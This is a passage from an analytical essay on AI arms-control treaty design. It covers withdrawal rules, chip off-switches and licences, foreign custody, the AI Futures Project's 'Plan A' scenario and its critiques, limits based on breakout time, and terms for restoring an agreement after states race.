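The MIRI draft lets members keep most of their chips in use, so Article XV is meant to prevent a member from withdrawing with those chips still usable on its territory. During the required 12 months' notice, a departing member must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they could readily find. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days'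 notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

They want these barriers because they fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. If a country left with its sealed chips, the others would have to plan for it to restart them quickly, whatever it said about its intentions. They could wait if it left without any chips. Even a chain of departures would be fairly harmless if every departing country obeyed the rule and gave up its chips. That assumes somebody is left to take custody of them, which might not be true if the United States and China both left.

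A might also use the notice period to race. In the worked example, a state with a million sealed chips needs about 12 months, so if A started reopening them on the day it gave notice, it would finish just as the notice expired. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a departing state to hand over its chips in monthly instalments, and B would then know within weeks whether A was cooperating. If A stopped handing them over halfway through, it would have 500,000 chips left and would need about 21 more months.

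If a great power broke the rule, another great power would probably have to enforce it, because a member of the Executive Council could block any order to give up its own hardware. The draft lets a single member take protective action without asking the council first, and other members promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. But a state that had left the agreement would no longer be bound by that promise, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

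Some sceptics expect China to avoid enforcement without leaving the agreement. NIPP (2026), the think tank that opposed extending New START, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block action against it. NIPP also expects AI rules to hurt the United States disproportionately. China has reason to distrust the United States too, which left the Iran deal in 2018 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, though it said Russia had cheated on the missile treaty.

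NIPP's evidence is about trade, where a government can dispute a breach for years. A chip handover would be easier to judge, because after a month it would be clear whether A had delivered the first instalment. But if the sceptics are right about A's intentions, the exit terms may not matter. A state that leaves lawfully loses all its chips, while one that stays and cheats keeps them until someone notices, so harsher exit terms strengthen the incentive to cheat.

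### Off-switches, licences and foreign custody

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's data centres, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. Fabs could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

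With an off-switch, a state could use its sealed chips only until its rival disabled them. If A and B disabled each other's stocks of a million chips on the first day of a breakout, both would have to wait for new chips. The race would then last 38 months instead of 12, as long as if they had destroyed the chips at the start, but they would also be just as exposed to a hidden reserve.

An off-switch also gives A an easy way to attack. If A had secretly found a way to protect its own chips, it could disable all of B's in the minute before A restarted. A wouldn't have to bomb anything, so it might be more willing to take the risk.

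Licences have the advantage that B can stop A's chips by doing nothing, whereas an off-switch works only if B's government decides to use it, perhaps after weeks of argument. But the licences would have to be short. If A had just renewed a one-month licence for a million chips, it could do about a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP before the licence expired. If the capability needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, A would have time to finish.

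Foreign custody needs no new hardware, so it is the easiest of these barriers to set up soon, but it depends on the host country. A small country with a million American chips on its territory would come under great pressure from both sides in a crisis, and either side might send troops to take or protect them.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, combines several of these ideas in a scenario it published in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "Plan A" because the group recommends it rather than predicts it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They start by declaring their chips and pausing all new training runs, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

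Inspectors would then trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, gives the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records. Owners would move the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. The project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

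In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two governments could get this far, because they would still have to trust each other's first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years. He also thinks the scenario wrongly treats Taiwan and other third parties as a side issue.

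Plan A, unusually, assumes that a long pause would probably collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran deal as precedents, and says the two countries should therefore try to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. They would keep building chips and use human-level AI to work on safety, but ban an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

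All those new chips would make a collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares them to flammable buildings put up while a fire burns outside the city. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also immediately use every algorithm that the members had published but agreed not to run.

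Under the project's Plan A, each country would keep its older chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach, and the new chips would be destroyed if the agreement failed. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Each country's chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the aim is to return everyone to where they stood before the deal.

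If both countries carried out the threat, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. Forethought gives the shares of computing power in 2040 as 35% for the United States and 20% for China, but the stored chips would be split 80% to 8%. China would therefore have more reason than the United States not to carry out the threat, even if the United States had cheated.

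Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centres to punish cheating. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike, but here the first strike would be the punishment itself. If the United States cheats and China destroys its data centres, the United States will destroy China's, so fear of retaliation discourages China from punishing the cheating. China could instead keep its chips and race. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American fabs and robot factories, and it would lose its own in return. By then, these would make up most of both economies. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destruction on this scale would be far greater.

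The need to decide quickly makes the decision harder, because by 2040 two days could be too long. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems might decide without human approval, but then a false alarm could harm both economies, and an AI would be in charge of the main protection against dangerous AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a similar kind of deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. A state could sabotage one project without putting its whole economy at risk, so its threat to do so might be easier to believe. The threat might also be less effective, since the target could repair the damage and try again.

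Another problem is that there is no option milder than mutual destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators think is unsafe. The president calls Xi, and "They bargain and threaten" until both agree to a ban. The critique says that governments would want to know how they would settle such disputes before putting their economies at each other's mercy. China might also worry that an unstable American president would destroy the chips for some unrelated reason. The United States might worry that China, if it became less dependent on chips, could gain by destroying everyone's. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

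One of the scenario's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. They think transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without a better procedure. The project estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo cites a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach: stop building chips and fabs, and let software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this is easier to undo, because members can build more computing power if they later decide they need it, whereas reducing an excess would mean persuading people to destroy something extremely valuable. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

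Plan A would have mixed effects on a second agreement. If the threat worked, there would be far fewer chips to count. But the members would have spent years publishing their algorithms, which neither country could take back.

### Limits set by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would adjust the limits on chips and models as algorithms improve. It borrows the Iran deal's idea of a minimum breakout time. The parties to an AI agreement would first choose how long a race should take, then work out which chips and models to allow. The proposal recommends a target of two to three years, in the hope that the actual length would be at least one year.

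Members could reach the target by keeping a powerful model and few chips, or a weaker model and twice as many chips. Under the proposal, companies would delete their strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, because good models help researchers build better ones. Deleting them would set anyone back no further than the best models already available for download.

The table applies this idea to two equal states with closed fabs, using the inputs from the worked example. It shows how many sealed chips each could keep at the start, and how many after a collapse and two years of research at the threefold rate.

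| Target race length | Chips allowed in the first round | Chips allowed in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 960,000 | 110,000 |
| Two years | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| Three years | 45,000 | impossible |

In the second round, the limit on stored chips for a two-year target falls by a factor of 50, although the computing needed falls only by a factor of nine. Newly made chips could do most of the smaller job within two years, so the states could keep few stored ones. A three-year target is impossible because each state could finish in 25 months with no stored chips. To meet it, the members would have to dismantle fabs as well as destroy their stored chips, so a long enough target turns a storage agreement into a destruction agreement.

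These numbers are less precise than they look. Iran's breakout time depended on kilograms of uranium and the speed of known machines, which could be measured, but nobody can measure C that way. If C were 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, a state with 400,000 sealed chips would finish in about four and a half months instead of two years. A margin that allows for the estimate being wrong by a factor of two or three doesn't protect against its being wrong by a factor of ten.

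The proposal would tighten the limits after a leak or a breach. If someone published a method that made training 20% more efficient, the members might have to delete their best permitted model and go back to an earlier one. If someone released a dangerous model for anyone to download, every member would have to give up some chips. This keeps the race long, but it penalizes honest members for what a cheat did. A state that relied less on AI than its rival might even welcome a leak.

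The members would also have to act quickly. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, and the computing needed could fall 27-fold in that time. Its technical body could revise the details sooner, but either the United States or China could veto the change.

### Terms for coming back

If A and B rebuild their agreement after a collapse, the same approach can help them work out what each has to give up. Inspectors should first cut power to the chips, then count them. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to register their clusters, which might be acceptable in a first agreement. But after a breakout, A could do about 40% of the necessary computing in that time if its million chips kept running. In the second round in the table, it could finish in five weeks.

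The new count would have to include chips that each state had made, bought or lost since the inspectors left. MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction could also cover missing chips. If A couldn't account for 50,000 chips, it would have to destroy another 50,000 from its declared stock, and could regain that allowance by finding the missing ones. The draft's challenge inspections would be too weak to support this count. The draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country, and the Executive Council has to approve each by consensus, so A could block an inspection of its own warehouse.

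Inspectors could then reseal the chips each state was allowed to keep and watch the rest being destroyed. They would also have to close the fabs again. A could delete its trained models in front of the inspectors, though hidden copies might remain.

To make up for that risk, B could ask A to destroy some of its chips. In the earlier example, A stopped after running its million chips for four months, with 42% of the computing done. If A then destroyed 42% of its stock, its next race would take 12 months again even if it had secretly kept the partly trained model. If B had responded three months after A and run its own chips for one month, it would have done about 10% of the work and would give up 10% of its stock. Both states would make these cuts in addition to any required because algorithms had improved. After two years of research at the threefold rate, A could keep only about 65,000 chips.

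This would take away A's lead without punishing A. If A had nothing else to fear, it would risk little by trying again, so B would want an extra penalty that B had no reason to waive. But B couldn't ask for too much, because A's chips would keep running during the talks, and each month would bring A closer to finishing.

B's position would be stronger if the states had destroyed their chips under the first agreement. For the first 18 months of a breakout, A would have no new chips or newly trained model, only refitted fabs, so it would have much less to give back.

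The two governments might never agree on who broke the first agreement. A could say, perhaps truthfully, that it restarted because a faulty sensor showed B reopening its warehouse. It would be easier to agree in advance that each state gives up chips in proportion to the computing it did during the collapse, whatever its reasons. Power records could give a rough estimate of that computing at declared sites if the meters kept running after the inspectors left.
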